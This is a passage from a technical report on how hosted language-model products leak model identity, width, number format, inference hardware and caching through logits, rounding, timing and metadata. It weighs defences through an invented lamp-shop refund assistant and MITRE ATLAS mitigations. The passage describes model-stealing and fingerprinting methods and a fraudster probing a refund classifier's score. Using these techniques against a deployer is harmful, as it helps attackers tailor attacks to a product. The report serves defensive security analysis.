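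The main obstacle is that providers have to install the hardware and choose to offer the proof. Cryptographic proofs of the calculation itself would remove the need to trust a chip, but they also require the provider's cooperation and have been very slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model. Researchers are still trying to make such proofs practical. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a proof-based audit that keeps the model's parameters secret. The audit is also meant to catch providers who charge for more tokens than they used, which customers cannot detect from the answers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to detect model substitution using only the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show users.

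## What numbers and timing reveal about architecture and servers

Even when a customer has confirmed which model a service runs, the developer may not have published the model's size, and the provider may not disclose the chips and software that run it. Researchers have inferred such facts from the scores a model assigns to possible next words, from rounding errors that occasionally change a word in an answer, and from the time an answer takes to arrive.

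### A model's width

By the time a language model is ready to score the possible next tokens, it has condensed the text so far into a list of d numbers, h. The number d is the model's *width*, which tends to be larger in larger models. The network's last layer multiplies h by a fixed table of numbers, W, to produce the logits:

logits = W × h

W has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Meta's first Llama models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but widths of only 4,096 to 8,192. Such a model produces 32,000 logits but cannot vary them independently, because they all depend on the same few thousand numbers in h. Every list of logits therefore lies in the same space of at most d dimensions.

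Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of 2. The rows of W are (1, 0) for token A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C, (2, 1) for D and (1, −1) for E. If a prompt produces h = (1, 2), the logit of D is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. Four prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | h | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
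| 3 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −4 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can work out the width. The logits for prompt 3 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2, and the logits for prompt 4 are twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. The logits for any further prompt would also be a weighted sum of those for prompts 1 and 2, so the width must be 2.

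With a real model, the tester collects more lists than the model's likely width and counts how many are independent. Rounding prevents any list from being an exact mixture of the others, so the tester uses *singular value decomposition*, which measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. True directions give large values and rounding errors give tiny ones, so the width is the number of values before the sharp drop.

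Two teams published this method in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested it on six open-weight models whose widths they knew. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five models. For GPT-2 Small they estimated 757 instead of 768, and then discovered that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

Commercial models were harder to measure, because no provider the researchers knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI returned the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let programmers add a number, or *bias*, to any token's logit. Together, these options let a tester work out the gap between two tokens' logits. Suppose a tester adds 20 to the logit of an unlikely token, and the interface then returns log-probabilities of about 0 for that token and −11 for the model's usual first choice. The unlikely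 token now leads by 11, so without the extra 20 it would trail by 9. A tester could measure four tokens per request, and needed to measure only slightly more tokens than the model's width, not the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

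OpenAI, which had given permission for the experiment, confirmed all five widths but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. The researchers also recovered the last layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. They could recover W only in a rearranged form, because different versions of W can produce the same logits if h changes to match. They saw no obvious way to recover the layers before it.

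A model's final normalisation step places h on a sphere. A later paper, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), explains how to use this to narrow down the possible rearrangements. It also proposes a way to detect a bottleneck one layer further in.

The second team, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, did publish an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 lists of probabilities in February 2024 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers traditionally choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted lists would have raised the count. The convention is weak evidence, since OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the first Llama models had widths of 5,120 and 6,656. The measurement better supports an upper limit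 of about 4,650.

Most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as Kimi K2.5 does, could have many more in total.

The space that a model's logits occupy can also identify the model. Finlayson and colleagues took an output from one saved version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and compared it with the spaces of other saved versions from the same training run. The output fitted only the space of the version that produced it, and not even those of the versions saved just before and after. This makes the method much more sensitive than any comparison of text. If a service's logits change but their space does not, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the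 space changes too, the last layer has changed. This sensitivity also makes the method less useful for catching a company that secretly sells someone else's open model, because the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly.

### What interfaces expose now

Google and OpenAI responded by restricting their interfaces. According to the web summary of *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Google acted first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* worked out that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer altered the log-probabilities the interface returned. Testers could therefore no longer use a bias to reveal an unlikely token's score. At about the same time, OpenAI began returning the 20 most likely tokens instead of five, as another user noted in *Does logit_bias remove tokens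 from top_logprobs*.

The change made the measurement more expensive but still possible. A tester can raise the bias on a token until the model chooses it, and the bias required shows how far the token was behind the model's first choice. Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack cost about ten times as much when the interface prevented them from combining a bias with log-probabilities.

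Programmers can still use both options, but not with every model. OpenAI warns that support for settings varies, particularly among the newer reasoning models.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, showed how to use 20 log-probabilities from a single response to infer the *number format* a provider uses when running a model, which determines how finely the computer rounds. Suppose the computer rounds every logit to the nearest quarter, and the vocabulary contains only three tokens, with logits of 2.25, 1.5 and 0.25. Their log-probabilities are about −0.475, −1.225 and −2.475. None of these is a multiple of a quarter, but adding 2.725 to each restores the original logits. The tester searches for a single shift that makes all the numbers fit a known format. Real formats have much finer steps, and the steps grow with the size of the number, but the principle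 is the same. The researchers found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had logits in a 16-bit format called BF16.

Most AI products give their users neither log-probabilities nor a bias setting, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full list of scores from an interface without a bias setting. The logit methods are therefore mainly useful to deployers, who can use them to check on their providers. An exception would be a product whose developers request log-probabilities for their own purposes and carelessly forward the provider's whole record to users. Those users could learn the number format from one answer, but not the width, which requires a bias setting.

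### Rounding errors that change an answer

While collecting probabilities from OpenAI, Finlayson and colleagues noticed that the same request could produce several slightly different sets of numbers. They suggested that OpenAI might be running copies of the model on different hardware. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues showed that these small numerical differences can affect the text of an answer enough to identify the hardware and software behind it.

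The differences arise because computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps matters. A computer that keeps only three significant digits, for example, would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would have no effect either. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and then 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. Chips and programs split long sums in different ways. When Wimbauer and colleagues gave two Nvidia chips a calculation whose exact answer is 1, the A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the H100 about 0.99999905.

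A language model performs billions of such operations for each token, and the errors accumulate. They rarely matter when one token is far more likely than the others, but they can decide the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B, always at temperature zero, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38% on one system, 50% on another, where it tied with "no", and 56% on a third, where "yes" became the model's answer.

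Several parts of an inference system can cause these differences. The *inference engine*, such as vLLM or SGLang, schedules requests and manages memory. The *attention software* computes how each token relates to others in the text. The chip does the arithmetic. Wimbauer and colleagues wrote four types of prompt, each meant to reveal rounding differences at a particular stage of inference.

| Task | Prompts | Stage it targets | What the researchers recorded |
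|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a string of rare characters from a text | 1,700 | writing an answer token by token | whether the string was correct |
| Answer a yes-or-no question | 5,000 | reading the prompt | whether the answer began with "yes" |
| Find a number in a very long text | 150 | reading a prompt in several pieces | whether the number was correct |
| Repeat a sentence or word 100 times | 100 | reusing stored results | how many repetitions appeared |

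They tested four engines, six kinds of attention software and three Nvidia chips, the H100, A100 and L4. Only ten pairs of engine and attention software work together, which made 30 systems across the three chips. On each system they ran three small open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They then trained a separate classifier to identify each component from the recorded answers.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
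|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| Chip | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At temperature zero, the classifiers made no mistakes with as few as 113 prompts. They could identify the engine from about ten prompts but needed close to 100 for the other components. Perfect accuracy is easier to reach without randomness, because a system that gets the same prompts under the same conditions gives the same answers. The classifiers only had to match those answers to a system they had already seen.

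At temperatures above zero, a model chooses words partly by chance, so the tester has to repeat each prompt. Wimbauer and colleagues used 50 repetitions, which for 113 prompts would mean 5,650 requests, although accuracy improved little after the first 10 to 20. Accuracy also varied widely between models. At a temperature of 0.6, the method identified the attention software 86% of the time with Qwen2.5-7B but only 37% with Llama 3.2.

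Some of the weaker results are less impressive than they look, because guessing can score almost as well. Nine of the 30 systems used FlashInfer, one kind of attention software, so always guessing FlashInfer would be right 30% of the time if the test covered all the systems equally. The method reached only 33% with Llama 3.2 at a temperature of 0.9.

The method also depends on what the tester already knows. Wimbauer and colleagues assume the tester knows the model and the system prompt, perhaps from fingerprinting and a leaked prompt. They tried three system prompts typical of chatbots, for a writing tutor, a travel guide and a personal trainer, and accuracy stayed at about 99.7% when the tester had the right one. Accuracy fell sharply when the tester had the wrong temperature. Classifiers trained on answers at one non-zero temperature and tested on answers at another identified the chip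 34% to 42% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

The tester must also be able to build working copies of the candidate systems to record their answers. That is possible for a service that runs an open-weight model on common software, but not for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which run their own models on systems that outsiders cannot reproduce. The researchers withheld one component at a time from training to test the method on unfamiliar systems. They could still identify the engine fairly reliably, but were less successful with the other components.

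Engines also process requests from many users together in *batches*, and the size of the batch affects the rounding. The method still worked fairly well with a batch size it had not seen in training, with accuracy between 68% and 99% depending on the model and component. But the researchers always put their prompts in the same position within the batch, and a customer of a busy service can't control that position.

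This method's evidence is in the text of the answers, so a deployer's software does not necessarily remove it. If the software passes prompts and answers through unchanged and always adds the same system prompt, a user could apply the method much as the researchers did. But many products add text that varies, such as today's date, the user's name or a retrieved document. This changes the calculation, and a near-tie that separated two chips may no longer be close. A shopping assistant may also refuse to repeat a sentence 100 times. Wimbauer and colleagues did not test such a product, so their perfect score applies to models that a tester can address almost directly.

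Rounding differences may also help explain why the copies that Cai and colleagues ran never exactly matched commercial services at temperature zero. Knowing which engine a service uses lets a customer set up a closer reference copy, but it also lets an attacker look up the engine's published security flaws.

### Faster answers to repeated prompts

Processing a long prompt takes a lot of computation, so many providers store the intermediate results and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words. This *prompt caching* shortens the wait before the first token of the answer, which users can measure.

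In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues used this delay to find out which providers cached prompts and which accounts shared the stored results. Each prompt was 5,000 random letters, so nobody else could have sent the same one. In each trial, they sent a prompt from one account up to 25 times, then used a second account to send a prompt with the same first 95%. They limited the answer to one token, so the total response time was the time to the first token. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for entirely new prompts, and concluded that a provider was caching only if such a difference would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

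In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected caching at 8 of 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared stored results among all their customers, so one customer could in principle learn that another had recently sent a prompt with a particular beginning. The researchers could not reconstruct other people's prompts because they could not reliably detect a single additional matching token. At least five providers made changes after hearing about the results.

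The audit also revealed the architecture of a closed model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. This *embedding model* converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Such models have two main architectures. In an *encoder*, each token's intermediate results depend on the whole text, while in a *decoder* they depend only on that token and the ones before it. A decoder can therefore reuse the stored results for the shared beginning of two texts that end differently. An encoder can't, because the different ending changes the results for every token.

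Gu and colleagues found that text-embedding-3-small responded faster when only the beginning of an input matched an earlier one. They checked that the embedding changed with the ending, so OpenAI was not simply returning a stored answer. OpenAI had not published anything about the model's architecture, but if the model is a transformer, the usual design for language models, it must be a decoder. This inference is stronger than the guess about gpt-3.5-turbo's width, which relied on developers' habits, because it follows from how encoders and decoders work.

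In the same experiment, when a repeated text produced a fast response, its embedding usually differed from the normal one by about 0.0001 or less in each number. The researchers thought OpenAI might be storing the cached results in a less precise number format. Some slower responses differed from both versions, possibly because they came from another type of chip.

Failing to detect caching is only weak evidence that a provider doesn't use it. Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in DeepSeek's response times, even though DeepSeek was caching prompts at the time and reported the number of cached tokens in its responses. Detection worked well for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more, but its accuracy fell towards chance as prompts became very short.

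If a product's system prompt is the same each time, a user could test for prompt caching by sending a long message twice and seeing whether the second answer starts sooner. But the deployer's server adds its own delays, and if it inserts the time or a new document ahead of the message, the two prompts no longer begin with the same text. If the product forwards a count of cached tokens, that would be much clearer evidence than the delay.

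Caching could also leak information between a deployer's users. Anthropic and OpenAI told customers that their chat models shared stored prompts within an organisation but not between organisations, and the audit confirmed this. But if a deployer sends all its users' requests through one account, the provider treats those users as one organisation. One user could then discover that another had sent a particular long document, if the document came at the start of the message and the timing was clear enough. Gu and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

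### The rhythm of a streamed answer

Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, so an observer can measure the time between pieces. In *LLMs Have Rhythm*, Alhazbi, Hussain and colleagues (2025) asked whether this timing could identify the model even when encryption hid the words.

In the first test, 16 small open-weight models ran on the same chip. The average time between tokens ranged from 2.9 milliseconds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 9.9 milliseconds for a Gemma model with 9 billion. Each model had its own pattern of pauses, even when the models wrote identical text. The patterns also depended heavily on the hardware. The same models took roughly ten times as long per token on an ordinary processor.

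The internet obscured these differences. With the models in Qatar and the user in Sweden, the average gaps rose to between 57 and 176 milliseconds, and the random variation was larger than the averages. Alhazbi and colleagues therefore calculated 36 statistics from short stretches of traffic, such as how irregular the gaps were and how packet sizes related to them, and trained a neural network on these statistics.

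They then applied this approach to ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They measured success with the *F1 score*, which is high only if a classifier both recognises most of a model's traffic and rarely mistakes other traffic for it. The score was 85% for traffic recorded on another day, 74% for traffic from another country, and 71% for traffic sent through a VPN, which relays it through an intermediate server.

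These results don't show how much of the pattern came from the models. The researchers used each company's models through that company's own website, so the neural network may have learned to recognise how the website packaged its text. When the network misidentified a model, it usually chose another from the same company, which we would expect if much of the pattern came from the website or the company's servers.

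More recent work also suggests that the way data is packaged reveals more about the model than the timing of the packets does. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open-weight models on their own server and identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. They divided the traffic into *bursts*, unbroken runs of packets in one direction. In a smaller comparison, burst statistics alone identified the model 94% of the time, compared with 67% for timing statistics alone.

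The size of the smallest burst was especially revealing. It rarely or never changed for a given model, and it took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that records added by the serving software could be responsible. Each piece of the answer might include a model identifier, and some names are longer than others. The encrypted traffic would then be leaking the length of the model's name rather than a property of the network.

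They also compared their 168 statistics with a simpler set of 35. As the number of possible models grew from 5 to 20, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 92.2% with the larger set and from 76.0% to 48.8% with the smaller one. All these figures assume that the correct model is among the candidates and that the observer has already recorded labelled traffic from each of them. The researchers captured the traffic as early on its path as they could, so it probably had little of the disturbance that Alhazbi and colleagues encountered between Qatar and Sweden.

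Neither team tested a product whose server receives an answer from a provider and sends it on to the user. Alhazbi and colleagues considered a company that secretly resells another company's model, but they assumed it would not alter the timing because slower answers would make customers suspicious. A VPN is a poor substitute for this test because it forwards encrypted packets without opening them. A deployer's server reads the text and puts it into new packets in its own format, which would remove the provider's packaging. It might still preserve some of the rhythm if it passed on each piece immediately. If it held back each sentence until it was complete to check it for harmful content, the user could measure only how long each sentence took, not the gaps between tokens.

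## Measures that reduce disclosure, and what they leave exposed

A deployer can hide model names, scores and error messages from users without making the product much less useful, because users rarely need them. Patterns in the answers are much harder to hide, because the product has to show users its answers.

### One response before and after cleaning

In this invented example, an online lamp shop has an assistant that answers customers' questions and approves refunds. The shop rents a language model, Heron, from a provider, Northlake. A separate classifier reads each refund claim and scores how likely it is to be genuine, from 0 to 1. Claims that score 0.6 or more get an immediate refund, and the rest go to a member of staff.

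A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The shop's server ends up with this record:

```
request_id:   northlake-7f31c
model:        heron-3-small-returns-ft-0911
answer:       Sorry about the lamp. Your refund is on its way.
claim_score:  0.8137
tokens:       read 1412, cached 1280, written 12
error:        attempt 1: heron-3-large over capacity, Northlake Frankfurt
timing_ms:    first_token 310, total 655
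```

After cleaning, the server sends the customer only this:

```
reference:    C-20418
assistant:    support
answer:       Sorry about the lamp. Your refund is on its way.
```

| Field | Who needs it | What a customer could learn from it | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request number | staff tracing a complaint | the provider, from the prefix | none, if the shop issues its own reference |
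| Model name | engineers comparing price and quality | the base model, its size, and that the shop fine-tuned it for returns | customers cannot check which model answered |
| Claim score | staff who review refunds | how each change of wording affects the decision | a refused customer gets less explanation |
| Token counts | whoever pays Northlake | the length of the hidden instructions, and clues to the tokenizer | none here, but a customer who paid by the token could not check the bill |
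| Error | engineers | the provider, its location and a second model | outside developers take longer to find faults |
| Timing | engineers | how busy the servers are | almost none |

The error is easy to overlook because the request succeeded. Heron 3 Large was too busy, so the server tried the smaller model. A customer who read the message would know that the shop's first-choice model had not answered. The token counts are also informative, because nearly all of the 1,412 tokens came from the shop, and the 1,280 cached ones are probably its fixed instructions.

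The safest way to clean a record is to copy only the approved fields into a new record. Deleting unwanted fields from the original fails when the provider adds a new one. If Northlake introduced a "served_by" field, a server that deleted only known fields would pass it on to every customer. Either method works only if the customer's app connects to the shop's server and never directly to the gateway or Northlake.

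### Names, headers and errors

A neutral name has to replace the real one in requests as well as responses. Fynn probably found Cursor's model identifier in a request leaving the user's machine, in which case removing it from responses would not have hidden it. The lamp shop's app should send the name "support" and let the server replace it with Heron's real name. The engineers still need the real name in their logs to trace a fault to a particular model.

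The shop can also instruct Heron to call itself the support assistant. MITRE includes such instructions in its "Generative AI Guidelines" (AML.M0021) but considers them most effective alongside software that checks what the model writes. Testers obtained the text of an instruction of this kind given to Ox Alpha.

Headers need the same treatment as the record, particularly if a gateway such as LiteLLM passes on the provider's originals. A server can remove all of the provider's headers by writing its own. Developers who build on the product may then lack the rate-limit information that shows how fast they can send requests, but the deployer can publish its own limits.

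When a request fails completely, the customer needs to know that it failed and what to do next. "Something went wrong, please quote C-20418" is enough in most cases, since staff can use the reference to look up the full error. Messages about errors the customer can fix, such as a message that is too long, should stay specific. But if the shop passes on Northlake's length limit, a tester can estimate Heron's context window by sending longer and longer messages until one fails. The shop can avoid this by setting a lower limit of its own.

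### Scores, logs and administrators

If the shop hides the claim score, the customer sees only the decision. The shop could instead round the score to one decimal place, which reduces the information in it from about 13 bits to about 3.5. Suppose a fraudster's claim scores 0.4212, and two changes to the wording each add 0.0178. The rounded score stays at 0.4 after the first change and rises to 0.5 after the second.

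| Changes made | Exact score | Rounded score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.4212 | 0.4 | sent to staff |
| one | 0.4390 | 0.4 | sent to staff |
| two | 0.4568 | 0.5 | sent to staff |

With the exact score, the fraudster sees that the first change helped. With the rounded score, the fraudster sees an effect only after making both changes, and cannot tell which of them mattered. With only the decision, neither change appears to do anything. Rounding slows the fraudster down, and hiding the score slows them much more, but someone who submits enough claims can still learn from the decisions.

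MITRE covers both options under "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation" (AML.M0002). It suggests showing fewer results, using broader categories, rounding numbers, and applying randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over slightly altered copies of the input. The name limits the measure to predictive AI, such as the shop's classifier, although AML.T0063, the entry for discovering outputs, also covers generative AI. The same reasoning applies to a language model's log-probabilities, which a deployer should withhold unless users clearly need them.

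Staff who handle disputed refunds still need the score. The shop can show them the full record for any reference number on a separate page behind a login. That information should stay out of the message the customer receives. Proofpoint also intended its scores for administrators, but its headers carried them back to outside senders.

Debug logs should stay on the server for the same reason. A vendor whose software runs on customers' machines, as Cylance's did, can require an administrator's password for the logs or encrypt the scores so that only its support team can read them. Both options slow down customers who are troubleshooting on their own, and neither helps much if the model is also on the customer's machine. Cylance's fix did not involve the log.

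### Query limits

MITRE recommends limiting requests by user, key, customer organisation or device, and combining short-term limits with longer-term quotas (AML.M0004). It warns that people can get around these limits by spreading requests over several accounts, and that the limits may not stop attacks that need few requests or use an offline model.

Suppose the lamp shop allows each account 50 messages a day, far more than an ordinary customer would send.

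| Test | Requests | Time with one account |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap's eight questions | 8 | less than a day |
| Identifying the inference system at temperature zero | 113 | 3 days |
| The same at a higher temperature, with 50 repetitions | 5,650 | 113 days |

A fraudster with 113 accounts could finish the last test in a day. The limit therefore seriously hinders someone who needs thousands of requests, but it has no effect on LLMmap. It also doesn't protect the product for long once an attacker has identified the model. As Pasquini and colleagues point out, the attacker can then do most of the work elsewhere, so the shop would see very few suspicious requests.

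### Which measures MITRE links to these leaks

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue links each mitigation to the attack techniques it addresses. The July 2026 release links only one mitigation to AML.T0047 (indirect access through a product) and four to AML.T0063 (discovery of outputs).

| Measure | Closest ATLAS mitigation | Linked to AML.T0047 | Linked to AML.T0063 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral names, clean headers, generic errors | Limit Public Release of Information (M0000) | no | no |
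| Hidden or rounded scores | Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (M0002) | no | yes |
| Encrypted scores | Encrypt Sensitive Information (M0012) | no | yes |
| Keeping the model off users' machines | AI Model Distribution Methods (M0017) | no | yes |
| Logins and separate views for administrators | Control Access to AI Models and Data in Production (M0019) | no | yes |
| Query limits | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (M0004) | no | no |
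| Records of requests and answers | AI Telemetry Logging (M0024) | yes | no |

The gaps in the table are probably oversights. AML.T0047 mentions metadata as a source of leaks, and M0000 advises limiting sensitive information in the metadata of deployed systems, but MITRE links that advice to other techniques, such as collecting public AI artifacts. Query limits are listed instead under AML.T0014 (identifying a model's family), where they help somewhat against testers who need many answers. In D3FEND, its separate catalogue of defences, MITRE had not yet connected AML.T0063 to any of the files or records that a defender might protect as of August 2026.

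The only measure linked to AML.T0047 is telemetry logging, which records a model's inputs and outputs. According to MITRE, logging can help a company find out whether it has sent sensitive model information to an attacker, and may deter attackers who want to stay unnoticed. It detects leaks but does not prevent them, which is perhaps the most a company can do about indirect access, since it cannot stop people from using its product.

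To tell whether a customer has seen Heron's name, the lamp shop has to log the cleaned record it sent as well as the raw one it received, because the raw record always contains the name. The log might also reveal a tester, such as a customer who submits one claim 40 times with small changes, or asks a lamp shop how to build a bomb.

But the log also holds everything the shop removed from its responses, so a leak like the one from DeepSeek's open database would expose that material. The shop can reduce this risk by restricting access and deleting old entries, though deleting them leaves less to examine if it discovers a leak late. It also has to apply the same rules to any monitoring company that receives a copy.

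### Blocking questions that identify a model

Cleaning the record doesn't affect fingerprinting, which needs only the model's answers. Pasquini and colleagues tested whether a deployer who knew LLMmap's methods could block it. Blocking a fixed list of questions would not work, because a tester could reword them, or replace one and retrain the classifier, for example by asking how to kill a person instead of how to build a bomb. The researchers therefore checked the model's answers, which they found more effective than checking the questions.

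The filter searched each answer for all or part of the name of the model or its developer, and for typical refusal phrases such as "I cannot provide". One version replaced any matching answer with the fixed sentence "I cannot answer that." The other replaced it with the answer of a model picked at random from LLMmap's list.

Both versions of the filter cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. The random answers worked better than the fixed sentence because they came from another model and so supplied false evidence instead of only removing evidence. MITRE similarly suggests using several different models to mislead attackers who are trying to discover a model's family (AML.M0006), but describes this only for predictive AI.

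Such a filter would interfere with ordinary replies in the lamp shop. "I cannot provide a refund for this item" is a valid answer there, but it contains one of the refusal phrases. If the shop used a Google model, the filter could block instructions for paying with Google Pay. If it used Microsoft's Phi, a partial match might block an address in Philadelphia. Random answers would require the shop to pay for other models and send them its customers' messages.

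A tester can also adapt by asking other kinds of question. When Pasquini and colleagues substituted these for the identity questions and harmful requests, LLMmap became about as accurate as it had been without the filter. The deployer could extend the filter to cover them, but everyday requests can also identify a model if the tester sends enough of them. The researchers drew their everyday requests from a public collection of 52,000 prompts. A tester could draw a fresh set each time and retrain, and the deployer would then have no way to distinguish the tester from an ordinary user.

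One paper concludes that there is probably no practical way to hide a model's behaviour while keeping it useful. It compares language models with operating systems. A program such as Nmap identifies an operating system partly from incidental details, such as the order of certain fields in its network messages. Manufacturers could agree on a single order, and every computer would work as before. A language model's choice of words is not incidental, because making two models indistinguishable would mean making them give the same answers, and customers choose between models because their answers differ.

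This argument is strongest for general chatbots, which have to answer almost anything. The lamp shop can refuse every question that isn't about lamps, orders or refunds. That would block most of LLMmap's eight questions, though Pasquini and colleagues did not test a product that narrow. The restriction would be less effective against a method like AdaptPrint, which writes questions to suit the product.

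### Hiding the inference system

Cleaning the record also leaves the rounding errors that identify an engine or a chip. Wimbauer and colleagues discuss several defences but tested none.

If every provider used the same software and chips, there would be no differences to detect. Other researchers have proposed such a uniform system to make results reproducible. Wimbauer and colleagues consider it feasible in a laboratory but unrealistic for commercial services, which have different budgets, speed requirements and model sizes. A provider that standardised alone would gain little, because its system would still differ from everyone else's, and more consistently.

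A provider could instead add random noise to the model's parameters or input to hide the small differences between systems. The noise would have to be strong enough to change some answers. Noise that hid the gap in the World Cup question, for example, would make Qwen2.5-7B answer "yes" to some requests and "no" to others, even at temperature zero.

Noise would mostly affect customers who need repeatable output. Developers often run coding tools, and software that passes a model's output to other programs, at temperature zero so that the same request gives the same result. Wimbauer and colleagues expect the loss of repeatability to be acceptable in most everyday products but perhaps not in medical decisions or safety-critical control. Even the lamp shop would have trouble if it let Heron decide refunds, since the same borderline claim might get different decisions at different times. Noise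 would also make it harder for an honest provider to pass a check such as Model Equality Testing.

Wimbauer and colleagues regard limits on the number and length of prompts as the easiest defence, because ordinary users would hardly notice them. The benefit of a length limit depends on the model. When they reduced their prompts to the smallest set that still worked at temperature zero, the set for Qwen3-4B contained the most long texts, so a length limit should hamper testing for that model. The set for Llama 3.2 consisted almost entirely of short yes-or-no questions, which a length limit would not block.

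A business that rents its model from a company running its own private system may need none of these measures, because testers cannot copy that system for comparison. A business that hosts an open-weight model on common software lacks this protection, because testers can run the same model and software themselves.

### What each measure closes

The table applies these measures to the lamp shop's assistant, assuming that customers can reach the model only through the shop's server. "Costlier" means that a tester needs more requests, accounts or preparation. The table omits logging, which detects leaks but does not prevent them.

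Timing remains largely exposed, because a customer can measure how long an answer takes even if the shop deletes the timing field. If the server streams the answer one token at a time, the breaks between pieces also show how the tokenizer divides the text, even after the shop removes the token counts. Sending each answer in one piece would hide these breaks, but customers would wait longer to see the first word.

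| Leak | Cleaned record | Query limits | Filtered answers | Added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name in responses and headers | closed | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Provider details in errors | closed | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Token counts | closed | untouched | untouched | untouched |
| Claim score | closed if hidden, costlier if rounded | costlier | untouched | untouched |
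| What refund decisions reveal about the classifier | untouched | costlier | untouched | untouched |
| Model's identity, from its answers | untouched | untouched | costlier | probably untouched |
| Engine and chip, from rounding errors | untouched | costlier | untouched | costlier |
| Response times and size of traffic | untouched | costlier | untouched | untouched |

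## The argument for limiting disclosure, and the argument for openness

Every measure in the lamp shop's table costs the shop or its customers something, so a deployer needs a reason to adopt it. The case for limiting disclosure consists of four claims:

1. AI products leak details of their underlying models.
2. Those details make attacks cheaper.
3. Withholding the details makes attacks more expensive again.
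4. Honest users lose less from the secrecy than attackers do.

The Proofpoint, Cursor and Ox Alpha cases are good evidence for the first claim. However, nobody knows how common such leaks are, and some attacks, such as the ID.me fraud, don't require a leak. The other three claims are more doubtful, and each holds better for some details than for others.

### What a model's name saves an attacker

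According to MITRE, attackers gather information about a target partly to tailor attacks to its models. Once they know the type of model, they can look up published research on its weaknesses and sometimes download finished attack code. Many organisations train an open model further on their own data, and an attacker who knows which open model was used can build a more realistic stand-in to practise on.

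A simple calculation shows roughly how much knowing the model's name could help an attacker. Suppose a product runs one of 42 models, the number on LLMmap's list, and all are equally likely. Suppose also that the attack has to be tailored to the right model, which takes 100 tries per model. An attacker who works through the models in random order reaches the right one, on average, at position (1 + 42) / 2 = 21.5, which takes 2,150 tries. An attacker who first asks LLMmap's eight questions needs 8 + 100 = 108, about a twentieth as many.

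But fingerprinting sometimes identifies the wrong model. The attacker then wastes 100 tries and has to work through the other 41 models, which takes another 2,100 tries on average. At LLMmap's best accuracy of 95.3%, the expected total is 108 + 0.047 × 2,100, or about 207. At 81%, its accuracy on models added to its database after training, the total is about 507.

If the deployer published the model's name, the attacker would need 100 tries. Secrecy therefore adds 2,050 tries for an attacker who guesses, but only about 100 to 400 for one who uses LLMmap. It protects best when the model is hard to fingerprint, such as in a narrow product that refuses off-topic questions or one whose model has been heavily fine-tuned.

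Guessing is also easier than the example suggests, because some models are far more popular than others and an attacker would start with those. If five models each ran 16% of products and the other 37 shared the remaining 20%, an attacker who tried the five first would need about 720 tries instead of 2,150.

Even an attacker who guesses could make most of these tries away from the product, by preparing 42 attacks on downloaded or rented models and sending the product only the finished ones. On average, the product would receive between 21 and 22 of them before one worked. An attacker who used LLMmap would send nine messages, the eight questions and one finished attack. Both would stay within the lamp shop's limit of 50 messages a day, so secrecy would add to the attacker's preparation but hardly improve the shop's chances of noticing. An attack that worked on the bare model may fail because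 of the product's system prompt, and then both attackers would need more messages.

### When one attack works on many models

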